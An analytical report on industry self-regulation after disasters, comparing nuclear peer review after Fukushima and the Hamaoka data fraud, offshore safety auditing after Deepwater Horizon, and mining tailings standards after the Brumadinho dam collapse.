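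In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, which stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers began to plan a breakwater and a seawall. That July a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask an engineering society for more research and leave the plant's design assumptions unchanged in the meantime. The next year the engineers proposed a special team, but managers turned them down. Okuyama (2026) reports in *TEPCO and its governance* that the public learned these details only when engineers testified at criminal trials between 2017 and 2019. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

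A reviewer watching operators and mechanics at work was unlikely to come across the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. In its review of the accident, INPO (2012) describes the plants as in good condition on the morning of the earthquake, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. Peer reviewers look at these things, so Fukushima Daiichi could probably have passed a competent review that day.

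WANO's members had warnings to share. Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that European countries greatly improved their protection against extreme events after a flood at the French plant Blayais in 1999, and that Japanese operators knew about it. Fukushima Daiichi had also flooded in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe disabled an emergency generator.

Six days after the 2011 tsunami, WANO told members to check whether their plants could cope with a similar disaster. Operators responded for every commercial reactor outside the two Fukushima plants. The most common gap, with 218 cases, was that equipment needed after an earthquake had not been built to withstand one. WANO could therefore get useful answers about extreme hazards within months of asking.

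### A regulator too close to the industry

The Japanese parliament's inquiry said TEPCO had great influence over its regulators while passing responsibility for safety to them. The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later discussed the disaster in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, written with Ninomiya. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. A separate independent inquiry found that companies could excuse themselves by saying they had followed government standards. INPO's founders had seen the same attitude in the United States before Three Mile Island.

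The old regulator was weak, but it could shut reactors down. In 2002 it ordered one of Fukushima Daiichi's to stop for a year because TEPCO had rigged a leak test. But it acted only after the deception had come to light, and the Carnegie Endowment criticises it for failing to review TEPCO's tsunami simulations. Neither the club nor the government was checking the assumption about tsunamis on which the plant's safety depended.

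### WANO's reforms

In October 2011 WANO's members voted unanimously for changes that included a review every four years with follow-up visits in between, a wider scope that covered plant design, and sanctions for members that did not comply (Kearney, 2011, *WANO expands scope of activities*). Members also agreed to reviews of company headquarters, where decisions such as Muto's are made.

Most of this seems to have happened. Dalrymple's figures imply that WANO carried out about 22 peer reviews a year between 1992 and 2010 and at least 30 a year from 2011 to mid-2013. Its staff was due to grow from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2014. Regaldo said that every reactor now reported events. In 2018 WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that WANO was reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, and that every member had had at least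 one headquarters review. WANO now also rates each plant from 1 to 5 and tells the plant's chief executive the result.

These accounts come from WANO's own leaders and measure activity rather than safety. They also suggest that the boldest reforms were scaled back. Sanctions are not among the 12 completed projects Prozesky lists. WANO checks how a company manages design information and responsibilities, but it does not evaluate the design itself. A reviewer today might therefore ask who at TEPCO was responsible for the tsunami estimate, which would be an improvement, but would not judge whether the seawall was high enough.

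### JANSI and INPO compared

Japan's nuclear industry replaced JANTI in November 2012 with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which it openly modelled on INPO. According to minutes published by the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), JANSI told it early on that it was far behind INPO and hoped to be clearly moving in INPO's direction within five years.

JANSI copied much of INPO's organisation. The conditions it considered necessary included free access to companies' information, direct involvement by chief executives and a staff made up 70% of its own employees (JANSI, 2014). It can also recommend that a company shut down a plant. JANSI had 204 employees in March 2021, about half as many as INPO had in 1985. The US industry then had roughly three times as many reactors as Japan has today, excluding those being decommissioned, so JANSI does not look understaffed.

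JANSI took longer to introduce ratings. It shared the results of a new overall assessment of plants with chief executives in November 2019, seven years after its founding. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission reports that the results also affected each company's membership fee. This is a useful substitute for INPO's link to insurance because a club can adopt it without help from insurers. But the fee is probably trivial compared with the income from restarting a reactor, and it gives no outsider a reason to demand improvements.

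JANSI's independence is harder to judge. In 2013 it promised that operators would have no influence over its technical evaluations, but since June 2018 its board has consisted of chief executives of the companies it evaluates. This may strengthen peer pressure, since the executives have to face one another, but it also gives them control of the organisation that criticises them. INPO faces a similar conflict. Also in 2018, a member of a government working group complained that JANSI could exert force only after the fact, and called for another body whose decisions would bind companies in advance (METI (2018), the minutes of Japan's industry ministry).

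The regulator changed as well. The NRA, founded in 2012, revised the safety standards, and *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) describes it as independent. But it started with far fewer inspectors than the NRC. An official told Insurance Journal (2016) that on-site inspections averaged 168 hours a year at each Japanese plant, compared with 2,000 in the United States. Japanese inspectors received two weeks of basic training, while US inspectors received two years. The NRA planned to hire at least 100 more people.

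### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

The most serious known test of the new system is the fraud at Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant. The plant is in an area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. To restart two of them, Chubu had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might face.

Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquakes under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. An outside committee of lawyers found that employees had picked the one they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average (Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026)). Suppose honest simulations averaged 1,000 units of shaking and the company preferred one at 800. By running many simulations and keeping 19 that averaged about 800, it could present the mild earthquake as typical. The committee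 confirmed misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records remained.

The manipulation began by about 2012, the year the industry founded JANSI. The committee found that employees had felt pressured because the restart was running late. Staff raised concerns internally in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA also missed the fraud, and in September 2023, after nine years of review, it accepted Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

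A whistleblower's tip to the NRA finally exposed the falsified earthquake data. The NRA investigated for months and suspended its review (ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026)). In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. According to Japanese media reports cited in 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026), the NRA's staff have put the case in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty is expected before the end of the year.

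Under Chubu's improvement plan, outside experts check whether future earthquake calculations can be reproduced and whether the one the company picks to represent them is a fair choice. The company also sends every report of suspected illegality to outside lawyers for advice (日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026)). These checks address how the fraud worked much more directly than a general review of the plant would.

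JANSI had some chance of noticing the problem, since it surveys staff about safety culture every three years and the operators' chief executives sit on its board. It may have privately warned Chubu about its culture, but its findings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed the problem or failed to get the company to act. They can't tell with INPO's evaluations of Davis-Besse either.

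At TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the failures concerned security. In 2020 an employee entered the control room using a colleague's identity card, and the NRA's inspectors later found that the company had not adequately replaced broken intruder detectors. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating the plant, and it did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. This case is weaker evidence about JANSI, because JANSI's peer reviews mainly cover safe reactor operation rather than security. It does show that the new regulator was willing to keep a powerful company's plant shut.

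### Which parts of INPO travel

In the cases that became public, people close to the work usually knew about the problem before any reviewer did. TEPCO's engineers knew about the tsunami estimate, and Chubu's employees knew about the earthquake data. The investigation into TEPCO's hidden inspection results in 2002 followed reports from General Electric, whose engineers had also reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. A club might learn more by giving such people a safe way to reach its reviewers than by relying on scheduled visits. But outsiders would not hear about a problem that JANSI or WANO persuaded a company to fix quietly.

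Visits, ratings and meetings of chief executives have been fairly easy to copy. A mutual insurer and a regulator with thousands of hours of inspections are much harder to reproduce, because a club can't create them by itself. The narrow scope of peer review explains Japan's failures at least as well as the lack of pressure from such an insurer and regulator does. At both Fukushima and Hamaoka, the weakness was in the assumed size of a natural disaster, and stronger penalties would not have helped, because reviewers never examined that assumption.

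The evidence can't separate these explanations. Japan got a new club, a new regulator and new safety standards at almost the same time, while nearly all its reactors were shut, so there are few operating records to compare. The worldwide accident record adds little. Felgate counts three major core-damaging accidents in 32 years, two in the decade before WANO and one in the 22 years after its founding. If the three had fallen at random over the whole period, there would still be a 23% chance of at most one in WANO's years. Even that figure makes the evidence for WANO look stronger than it is, because starting the count with the accident at Three Mile Island inflates the accident rate before WANO.

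## Offshore drilling: what the Deepwater Horizon investigations found and what followed

American oil companies also considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but the club they built was much weaker. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig, about 50 miles off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 of the 126 crew, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 86 days.

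### Seventeen years of voluntary practice

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the oil industry's main US lobby and has also written nearly 700 of the industry's technical standards. In 1991 the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), began work on a rule that would have required every operator (the company in charge of a well or platform) to run a safety-management programme. According to Nieves-Zárate's *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, API asked MMS to wait while it wrote its own standard. MMS agreed and helped draft it. The standard, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), came out in 1993. It called for operators to analyse hazards, review changes to equipment and procedures, keep critical equipment in good condition and investigate accidents, but adoption was voluntary.

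MMS promoted RP 75 with seminars, letters and workshops, and at first this seemed to work. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of offshore production reported that they had a programme. By 2006 the share had fallen to about 60%, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the rule eventually issued by MMS's successor, BOEMRE. The rule also reports that 54% of operators had a programme in 2009, some of them without all the parts of RP 75. That figure counts companies instead of production, so it does not necessarily mean that coverage had fallen further.

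MMS tried again to make programmes compulsory in 2006 and 2009, the second time with only four of RP 75's elements. API replied that the industry had an admirable safety record, that companies could adapt voluntary programmes to their own needs, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. The last point was fair, but when MMS analysed incidents from 2000 to 2009, it traced most of them to human factors, which a management system is meant to address, rather than to failed equipment. E&P's *Safety environmental management system requirements change* reported that the final rule was expected in June 2010, but the blowout happened that April.

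Wider adoption of RP 75 would probably not have prevented the Macondo blowout. BOEMRE budgeted nothing for the busiest operators to set up safety programmes because all of them already had one. BP was presumably among them, since it had overtaken Shell as the leading company in the Gulf. The voluntary system therefore seems to have failed at Macondo because an existing programme did not work well enough. No outsider had to check whether such programmes worked.

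### What the National Commission found

The main official inquiry was the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), whose findings on the industry are in *Changing Business as Usual*. The Commission concluded that BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton had made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Because Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies around the world, the Commission blamed the industry's safety culture as well as BP's.

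The Commission also blamed API's double role as standard-setter and lobbyist. Industry officials told it that API's safety standards had increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The Interior Department had copied many of these standards into federal rules, so their weaknesses could become part of the law. There were no meaningful rules on testing cement, or on the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas can leak into a well. API had also opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped regulators identify risks. The criticism of API's standards rests on insiders' accounts, and a comparison with other countries' standards would have been stronger evidence. But it fits the theory of clubs, in which a sponsor that needs every member's consent has trouble setting demanding rules.

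Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The Commission took this as a sign that national regulation and culture matter. Soon after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began requiring companies to show the regulator, in a "safety case", how they would control a project's hazards before starting work. The comparison of death rates makes it hard to argue that the deaths were an unavoidable part of drilling at sea, but it does not adjust for differences in the work, and it mostly measures everyday accidents rather than blowouts.

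BP shows why that difference matters. The company reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, 15 people died at its Texas City refinery and one of its Alaskan pipelines leaked 212,252 gallons of oil. A month before the blowout, reviewers working for Transocean surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew and found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. Yet 46% of those surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Like Fukushima Daiichi, the rig might well have passed a peer review.

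### The case for an INPO for oil

The Commission urged the industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO. One company's blowout had hurt all the others, so they shared an interest in preventing another. Government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise, partly because the government could not pay as much. The public owns the oil under federal waters, so the government could make membership a condition of drilling there. That condition would have given the institute at least as much leverage over its members as INPO gets from its link to the nuclear insurer.

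The institute was meant to supplement government regulation. The Commission cited coal ash as a warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had left coal ash to a voluntary plan by the power companies, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

The Commission believed API could not run the institute because API had long opposed safety rules and worked by consensus. The Commission's staff also wanted the institute to have the power to reward and punish companies, Insurance Journal reported. API objected that one incident should not cast doubt on a whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. API was already developing its own deepwater safety programme.

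The Commission somewhat overstated the case for its model. It said that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close Peach Bottom, although the NRC acted on what General Electric's engineers had reported. It also treated Responsible Care as a success for peer pressure, which is hard to reconcile with the pollution studies.

It was more careful about the ways in which oil differs from nuclear power:

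- INPO inspected 66 fixed sites with a small number of reactor designs. Drilling rigs move between wells with different geology, and their technology keeps changing. There were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites, but far more offshore operations in total.
- The industry ranges from global companies to small independents, and operators hire contractors for critical work. Nuclear companies had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so this obstacle might not be permanent.
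- Oil companies feared that inspectors on loan from competitors would see their technology, and that joint safety work could lead to antitrust claims.

Another obstacle was that insurers had less reason to police offshore companies than the nuclear companies' mutual insurer had to police its members, because federal law capped an offshore company's liability for a spill's damages at $75 million. The cap did not apply to clean-up costs or in cases such as gross negligence. Small operators said they could not afford the premiums that a much higher cap would bring.

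### What the industry and the government built

In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as a unit of its own standards and certification division. It differs from the Commission's design in nearly every respect:

| | Commission's design | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to API | Separate | API approves its board members, charter and yearly plans |
| Membership | Government could make it a condition of drilling | Compulsory only for API members that operate offshore |
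| Inspectors | Its own staff, plus experts on loan from companies | Outside firms that it accredits |
| Chief executives | Active support for tough audits | No forum where they press one another to improve |
| Audit results | Companies could report scores to their boards and insurers | Operators send audit reports to the regulator |
| Penalties | Commission staff wanted the institute to impose them | The regulator penalises operators |
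| Standards | The best in the world, with RP 75 as a starting point | Guidance based largely on RP 75 and the federal rules |

In March 2021 the Center had 18 members, including 11 operators, while about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors worked in US waters. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) puts the members' share of production at about 60%. Its assessment of the Center's link to API is more favourable than the Commission's would have been. The Center belongs to API's technical side, which is organised separately from its lobbying, and sharing API's administration has left more money for safety work. The Center has also cut its membership fee to a nominal sum, which attracted smaller companies.

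An independent institute might have faced some of the same difficulties. The National Academies think that fear of lawsuits discourages offshore companies from sharing information as openly as airlines and nuclear operators do. Moving the Center out of API would not remove that fear.

The government went further, making the whole of RP 75 compulsory in October 2010. Operators that broke the rule risked fines or losing their right to operate. Since 2011 a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), has enforced these requirements. A second rule, in 2013, gave workers the authority to stop unsafe work and required operators to set up a way to report dangerous conditions. It also required independent audits, normally every three years.

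In 2015 BSEE approved the Center as the only body that accredits auditors in this system, and it has written several of the Center's standards into federal rules. BSEE can reject an operator's plan for correcting faults, order an extra audit or carry out its own. However, Nieves-Zárate points out that the rules contain no penalties for the Center if it accredits auditors badly.

### What four rounds of audits found

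The clearest change since 2010 is that far more companies have a safety-management programme. After seventeen years of persuasion, 54% of operators had one. By the third round of audits, completed between 2017 and 2020, every operator in BSEE's analysis had one. The Center deserves little credit for this increase because the law required operators to have a programme.

The strongest case for the Center is that it improved the audits. In the first round, operators could use their own staff as auditors, and methods and reports varied so much that BSEE could not judge how well many of the programmes worked. The second round was more consistent, which BSEE credited to the Center's accreditation scheme. But the 2013 rule had also stopped companies from auditing themselves, so here too the Center's effect is hard to separate from the law's.

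Better audits did not necessarily focus on the greatest dangers. In 60 second-round audits, 47% of findings were deficiencies, but BSEE complained that auditors had assessed programmes in general terms instead of examining particular operations such as drilling. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations*, which analysed the third round, found more deficiencies among operators with older facilities in shallow water than among those producing mainly from newer deepwater leases. BSEE's *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024) recommended changing the regulation to close remaining gaps.

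A simple comparison of the Center's members with other companies would be misleading. Until 2015 only deepwater companies could join, and they would probably have had better audits than shallow-water companies even without the Center's work. A fairer test would use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in audit results at small companies that joined after the fee fell with the change at similar companies that stayed out. BSEE receives the audit reports that such a study would need.

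### Accidents since 2010

The Center's first performance report covered 2013. *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), an article for API, highlights the report's "three zeroes": no deaths, no losses of well control and no spills of 10,000 gallons or more among members. Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015) specifies that the first two results were for the deepwater Gulf.

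One good year is very weak evidence about the risk of a blowout. The Commission listed 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. None of them occurred at a BP well in the four years from 2003 to 2006, yet BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010. Disasters are also too rare to show much about whether drilling has become safer. The Ixtoc spill off Mexico in 1979 and the Macondo spill were 31 years apart. At that rate, there would be about a 66% chance of no such spill in the Gulf in the next 13 years, even if nothing had become safer.

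The Center's figures are also incomplete. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the Center with strengthening companies' management systems and spreading good practice, but says that voluntary reporting limits the value of its performance reviews. A separate reporting scheme that BSEE funds, SafeOCS, covered companies responsible for 92% of production by July 2022, but few workers report to it directly. The aviation scheme it is modelled on receives about 100,000 reports a year and gives people who report their own mistakes legal protection, which offshore workers lack.

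Federal data on injuries and spills look better, but BP's record before 2010 is reason enough not to treat such improvements as evidence about blowouts. BSEE's *Results, Not Excuses*, a promotional document, reports that 2018 and 2019 combined the highest offshore oil production with the lowest volume spilled. It also ranks the offshore industry second-best among high-hazard industries, after nuclear power, for injuries and illnesses in 2019.

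The National Academies found that BSEE's incident figures were generally low and improving, but were not enough to show whether the risk of a major accident had changed over the decade. The newer indicators from the Center and SafeOCS had not been collected for long enough to show a trend.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to either the Center or the safety-management rules. Over 11 years, companies removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms for economic reasons, which reduced injuries and minor spills. Congress funded nearly twice as many inspectors in the Gulf. A 2016 rule tightened requirements for well design and for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, although BSEE relaxed parts of it in 2019. API adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards, and the industry built equipment to cap a leaking well. Any of these changes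 could have lowered the risk of a blowout or limited the damage from one.

The new rules probably did more for safety than the Center, because they applied to every operator and carried penalties. But no study has shown how much either reduced the chance of another blowout like Macondo. The National Academies found that commitment to safety management was still uneven, and saw little sign, apart from the Center's creation, that companies were working together to improve the industry's safety culture.

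### The rules in 2026

Making a voluntary standard compulsory can also tie the law to an outdated version. API (2019) announced a new version of RP 75, partly to encourage contractors to use it. BSEE's rules had still not adopted this version when the National Academies reported in 2023, so the industry's standard was ahead of the law, as it had been before October 2010.

In July 2026 the Interior Department undid one of the reforms that followed Macondo by merging BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore land to oil companies (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Reformers had separated the two jobs so that the pursuit of revenue would not weaken safety oversight, and some former investigators warn that combining them could weaken it again. The danger is uncertain, because the National Academies found no compelling evidence that either BSEE or MMS had acted improperly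 in overseeing the industry. However, MMS took 19 years to produce a rule that API did not want, and only after a disaster.

In August the new agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, proposed easing safety requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. This is the Trump administration's second attempt to do so, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026). The Interior Department says it will maintain strong safety and environmental oversight (*Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, Oil & Gas Online).

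The Center depends heavily on that oversight. Federal rules require operators to use auditors it accredits, and an audit has force only if the regulator reads the report and insists on corrections. BSEE published little about the results between 2015 and 2019. In 2016 the federal Chemical Safety Board had warned, in a passage Nieves-Zárate quotes, that unless BSEE checked the quality of the audits itself, the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation".

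## Mining codes: audits and company disclosures before and after Brumadinho

Mining companies also use outside auditors, whose worst failure was at Brumadinho, Brazil. In September 2018 a German inspection company declared a mine-waste dam there stable. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. The industry has since adopted a much stricter standard for such dams, but most evidence about compliance still comes from the mining companies themselves.

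Tailings are the wet, finely ground rock left after a mine extracts the metal. Mines produce about 13 billion tonnes of them a year, according to industry figures in *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report*. Most mines store them behind a dam, which they raise in stages as the waste accumulates. In the cheapest design, called "upstream", each new stage of the dam rests partly on older tailings. If these are loose and full of water, a small disturbance can make them flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction. The dam also has to stand long after the mine has closed and stopped earning money.

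### Four codes and their auditors

The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) is a club of large mining companies. In 2016 it had 25 members, including BHP, Rio Tinto and Vale, and each company's chief executive sat on its council. Members must follow ten broad principles and obtain outside assurance that they are doing so. In 2020 ICMM added more detailed expectations for roughly 650 sites in more than 50 countries, Mining Magazine reported. But each site assesses itself, and outsiders validate the results only at priority sites, according to an ICMM presentation (2026).

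The Cyanide Code covers only cyanide, which gold mines use to dissolve gold out of ore. It followed a spill in Romania in 2000 that contaminated rivers as far as the Danube. Towards Sustainable Mining is compulsory for members of the Mining Association of Canada. The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA) resembles the Forest Stewardship Council in that mining companies share control with environmental groups, unions, affected communities, buyers and investors.

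| Code | Who checks a mine | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| ICMM principles | The mine itself, plus outsiders at priority sites | Membership |
| Cyanide Code | Outside auditors, every three years | The certificate |
| Towards Sustainable Mining | The mine itself every year, plus an outside verifier every three years | A lower published grade, or membership |
| IRMA | Outside auditors | A lower published level of achievement |

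Under all four codes, the mining company normally hires and pays the outside auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. IRMA's detailed public audit reports at least let outsiders judge the auditor's work. ICMM's members publish their results in their own sustainability reports.

### What the auditor knew at Brumadinho

In 2015 a dam collapsed at Samarco, a Brazilian mine owned jointly by BHP and Vale, and killed 19 people. Mining Technology reports that Vale was not an ICMM member at the time, and that ICMM commissioned a report on the disaster but did not add the findings to its membership criteria. This account is a little harsh, because ICMM did write new tailings commitments for its members.

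ICMM's *Position statement on preventing catastrophic failure of tailings storage facilities* (2016) lists Vale as a member. It gave companies until November 2018 to define who was responsible for each dam, manage its risks, prepare for emergencies and arrange internal and external reviews. However, it set no minimum level of stability and did not say who should choose the reviewers, and ICMM had no inspectors of its own.

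Vale's dam at Brumadinho collapsed on 25 January 2019, two months after the deadline. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 in counts that include two unborn children. An auditor had found drainage problems at the dam in 2003 and recommended a study of liquefaction in 2010, according to an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An expert committee appointed by Vale's board later concluded that people had known that the dam was fragile and that the risk needed reducing.

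The company that certified the dam in 2018 was TÜV SÜD. Engineers judge a dam's stability partly by its factor of safety:

$$F=\frac{\text{strength available}}{\text{strength needed to prevent sliding}}$$

A dam with a safety factor below 1 should fail, and one with a factor of 1.3 has 30% more strength than it needs. But nobody can measure the strength of every part of a dam, so the result depends on assumptions. If a dam needs 100 units of strength, an engineer who assumes it has 105 gets a factor of 1.05, and one who assumes 130 gets 1.3. An auditor under pressure can therefore turn a failing result into a passing one by assuming the dam is stronger.

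Investigators suspect that something like this happened:

- In March 2018 TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage.
- In May one of its experts warned at least three colleagues and a Vale representative that the dam was unstable. According to the Brazilian investigation, cited in Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, he said that the necessary work would stop the mine for two to three years.
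- TÜV SÜD's employees found that the dam did not reach the required factors. Instead of refusing to certify it, they allegedly used new and faulty calculations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account of the German criminal investigation. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.
- An August report certified the dam as sound, Insurance Journal reported, but noted cracks in drainage channels and recommended equipment to detect tiny movements in the soil.

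Brazilian prosecutors suspected Vale's representatives of pressing the inspectors to change their initial audit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale for misleading investors, alleging that it had manipulated several dam audits and obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates since 2016 (SEC, 2022). The SEC also alleged that the Brumadinho dam had fallen short of international safety standards for years while Vale's sustainability reports assured investors that all its dams had certificates.

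Vale settled with the SEC for $55.9 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023), the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud. The American case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Vale had corrupted the audits. In its defence, TÜV SÜD (2019) stated that its declaration described the dam's condition when TÜV SÜD sent it to Vale.

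The documents are stronger evidence against the audit system than against any one person. If the investigators' account of the May warning is right, both the auditor and its client, Vale, knew of the danger months before the collapse, and the auditor issued the certificate anyway. More frequent audits would have helped little while the auditor had reason to please Vale and nobody independent saw the first calculations.

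### What it cost Vale

The collapse cut Vale's market value by more than $4 billion, according to the SEC, and the settlement was only about 1.4% of that. Investors did penalize Vale heavily, but only after the disaster.

ICMM was gentler, keeping Vale in its working group on tailings and letting it contribute to the review of the disaster. ICMM's chief executive, Tom Butler, told Mining Journal that he thought this was appropriate. He had a point, because a company whose dam has just collapsed knows things that other members need to learn, and it would probably share less after expulsion. But ICMM could have suspended Vale's membership and still required it to hand over its evidence. Letting Vale help review standards so soon after the collapse gave other members little reason to fear being punished for a similar failure.

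### The 2020 standard

After Brumadinho, ICMM shared control of the new rules with outsiders by convening the Global Tailings Review with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network. Global Tailings Review's *Remembering Brumadinho* describes a public consultation in seven languages on a draft released in November 2019. The three organisations launched the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management on 5 August 2020.

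The standard has 77 auditable requirements under 15 principles, according to Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* (2025). Several of them address weaknesses that Brumadinho exposed:

- A named executive must be accountable for the safety of the company's dams and report on them to the board.
- Independent reviewers must examine a dam throughout its life. The most dangerous dams also need a full safety review every five years and the others every ten, and the same contractor cannot carry out two of these reviews in a row.
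- Employees and contractors must have a confidential way to report concerns, and the company must not retaliate against them.
- The company must publish information about its dams and prepare for emergencies with the people who live downstream.

The ban on consecutive reviews reduces a reviewer's financial incentive to please the company but does not remove it, because the company still chooses the reviewer and may own dozens of other dams that need reviewing.

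The standard sorts dams into five classes according to the damage they could do. For loss of life, the classes are roughly as follows:

| Class | Deaths if the dam fails |
|---|---|
| Low | None expected |
| Significant | Unspecified |
| High | 1–10 |
| Very high | 10–100 |
| Extreme | More than 100 |

Harm to the environment, livelihoods and infrastructure can also put a dam in a higher class. The classes don't account for how likely a dam is to fail. Suppose an extreme-class dam would kill 200 people if it failed but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, while a badly maintained high-class dam would kill 5 people and has a 1 in 100 chance. The first would cause an average of 0.02 deaths a year and the second 0.05, so the dam in the lower class is more dangerous.

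ICMM's members promised that dams in the top two classes would conform by 5 August 2023 and all the others by 5 August 2025.

### Investors as enforcers

Investors, with the Church of England Pensions Board among the leaders, pressed companies outside ICMM to follow the standard too. In 2019 the board and other investors asked hundreds of mining companies to publish details of their dams.

Around the 2023 deadline, the Church of England reported that 77 listed companies had committed to the standard. Another 36 were considering it or using Towards Sustainable Mining instead. Together the 113 companies made up 64% of the listed industry's market value. The Pensions Board also published the names of 126 smaller companies that had not yet confirmed they would adopt it.

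This resembles the pressure that buyers put on Chilean timber companies, except that it works through the cost of capital. It has probably done more to spread the standard than ICMM could have alone, since ICMM has no authority over non-members. But commitments are easy to make until somebody checks them, and publishing names has less effect on companies without stock-market investors.

### Conformity at the two deadlines

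By the first deadline, ICMM's members had to publish the status of each dam in the top two classes and summarise their plans to close any gaps, according to Mining Weekly's *ICMM members to reveal progress on implementing tailings standard in August*. UNEP and PRI analysed how much of this information members had disclosed for 238 dams.

ICMM's report on the second deadline combined the members' disclosures. Global Mining Review's *ICMM publishes report on members’ collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM* gives these results:

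| Dams | Deadline | In full conformance, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme and very high | August 2023 | Over 80% |
| High, significant and low | August 2025 | 53–65%, depending on the class |
| All 836 | – | 67% |

About 276 dams therefore did not fully conform. The result for the most dangerous dams is more worrying because their deadline had passed two years earlier. If there were still about 238 of them, as many as 47 did not fully conform.

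Progress varied between companies. Freeport-McMoRan reported full conformance at all its relevant dams, according to CIM Magazine. Rio Tinto disclosed the status of 98 dams and had a few items left to finish, according to Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto reports progress in achieving global tailings management standard conformance*. In Africa, 62% of 115 dams fully conformed, according to Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025). ICMM's totals imply a rate of about 68% elsewhere, only about six percentage points higher.

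ICMM's Emma Gagen told CIM Magazine that the standard is very demanding and that companies cannot work on every requirement at once. The missed deadlines make the figures somewhat more credible, since a club interested only in appearances could have reported a better number. Cartwright credits the standard with bringing dam safety to company boards and increasing spending on monitoring. Both changes are plausible and could matter more than the percentage, but most of the evidence for them comes from the industry.

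### An institute that has yet to certify a dam

The standard needed an independent body to check compliance. The Church of England announced the plan for one at an investor summit, and ICMM, UNEP and PRI launched the Global Tailings Management Institute in January 2025. According to UNEP, the institute, based in South Africa, is supposed to oversee independent audits and certify dams.

The institute began developing its audit protocols only in April 2026. In Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence* (2026), campaign groups complain that the institute cancelled a workshop on its progress with six days' notice and no explanation. They asked for a timetable and a formal guarantee of the institute's independence from the industry. More than six years after the standard came out, the institute has not finished the protocols it needs to certify a dam.

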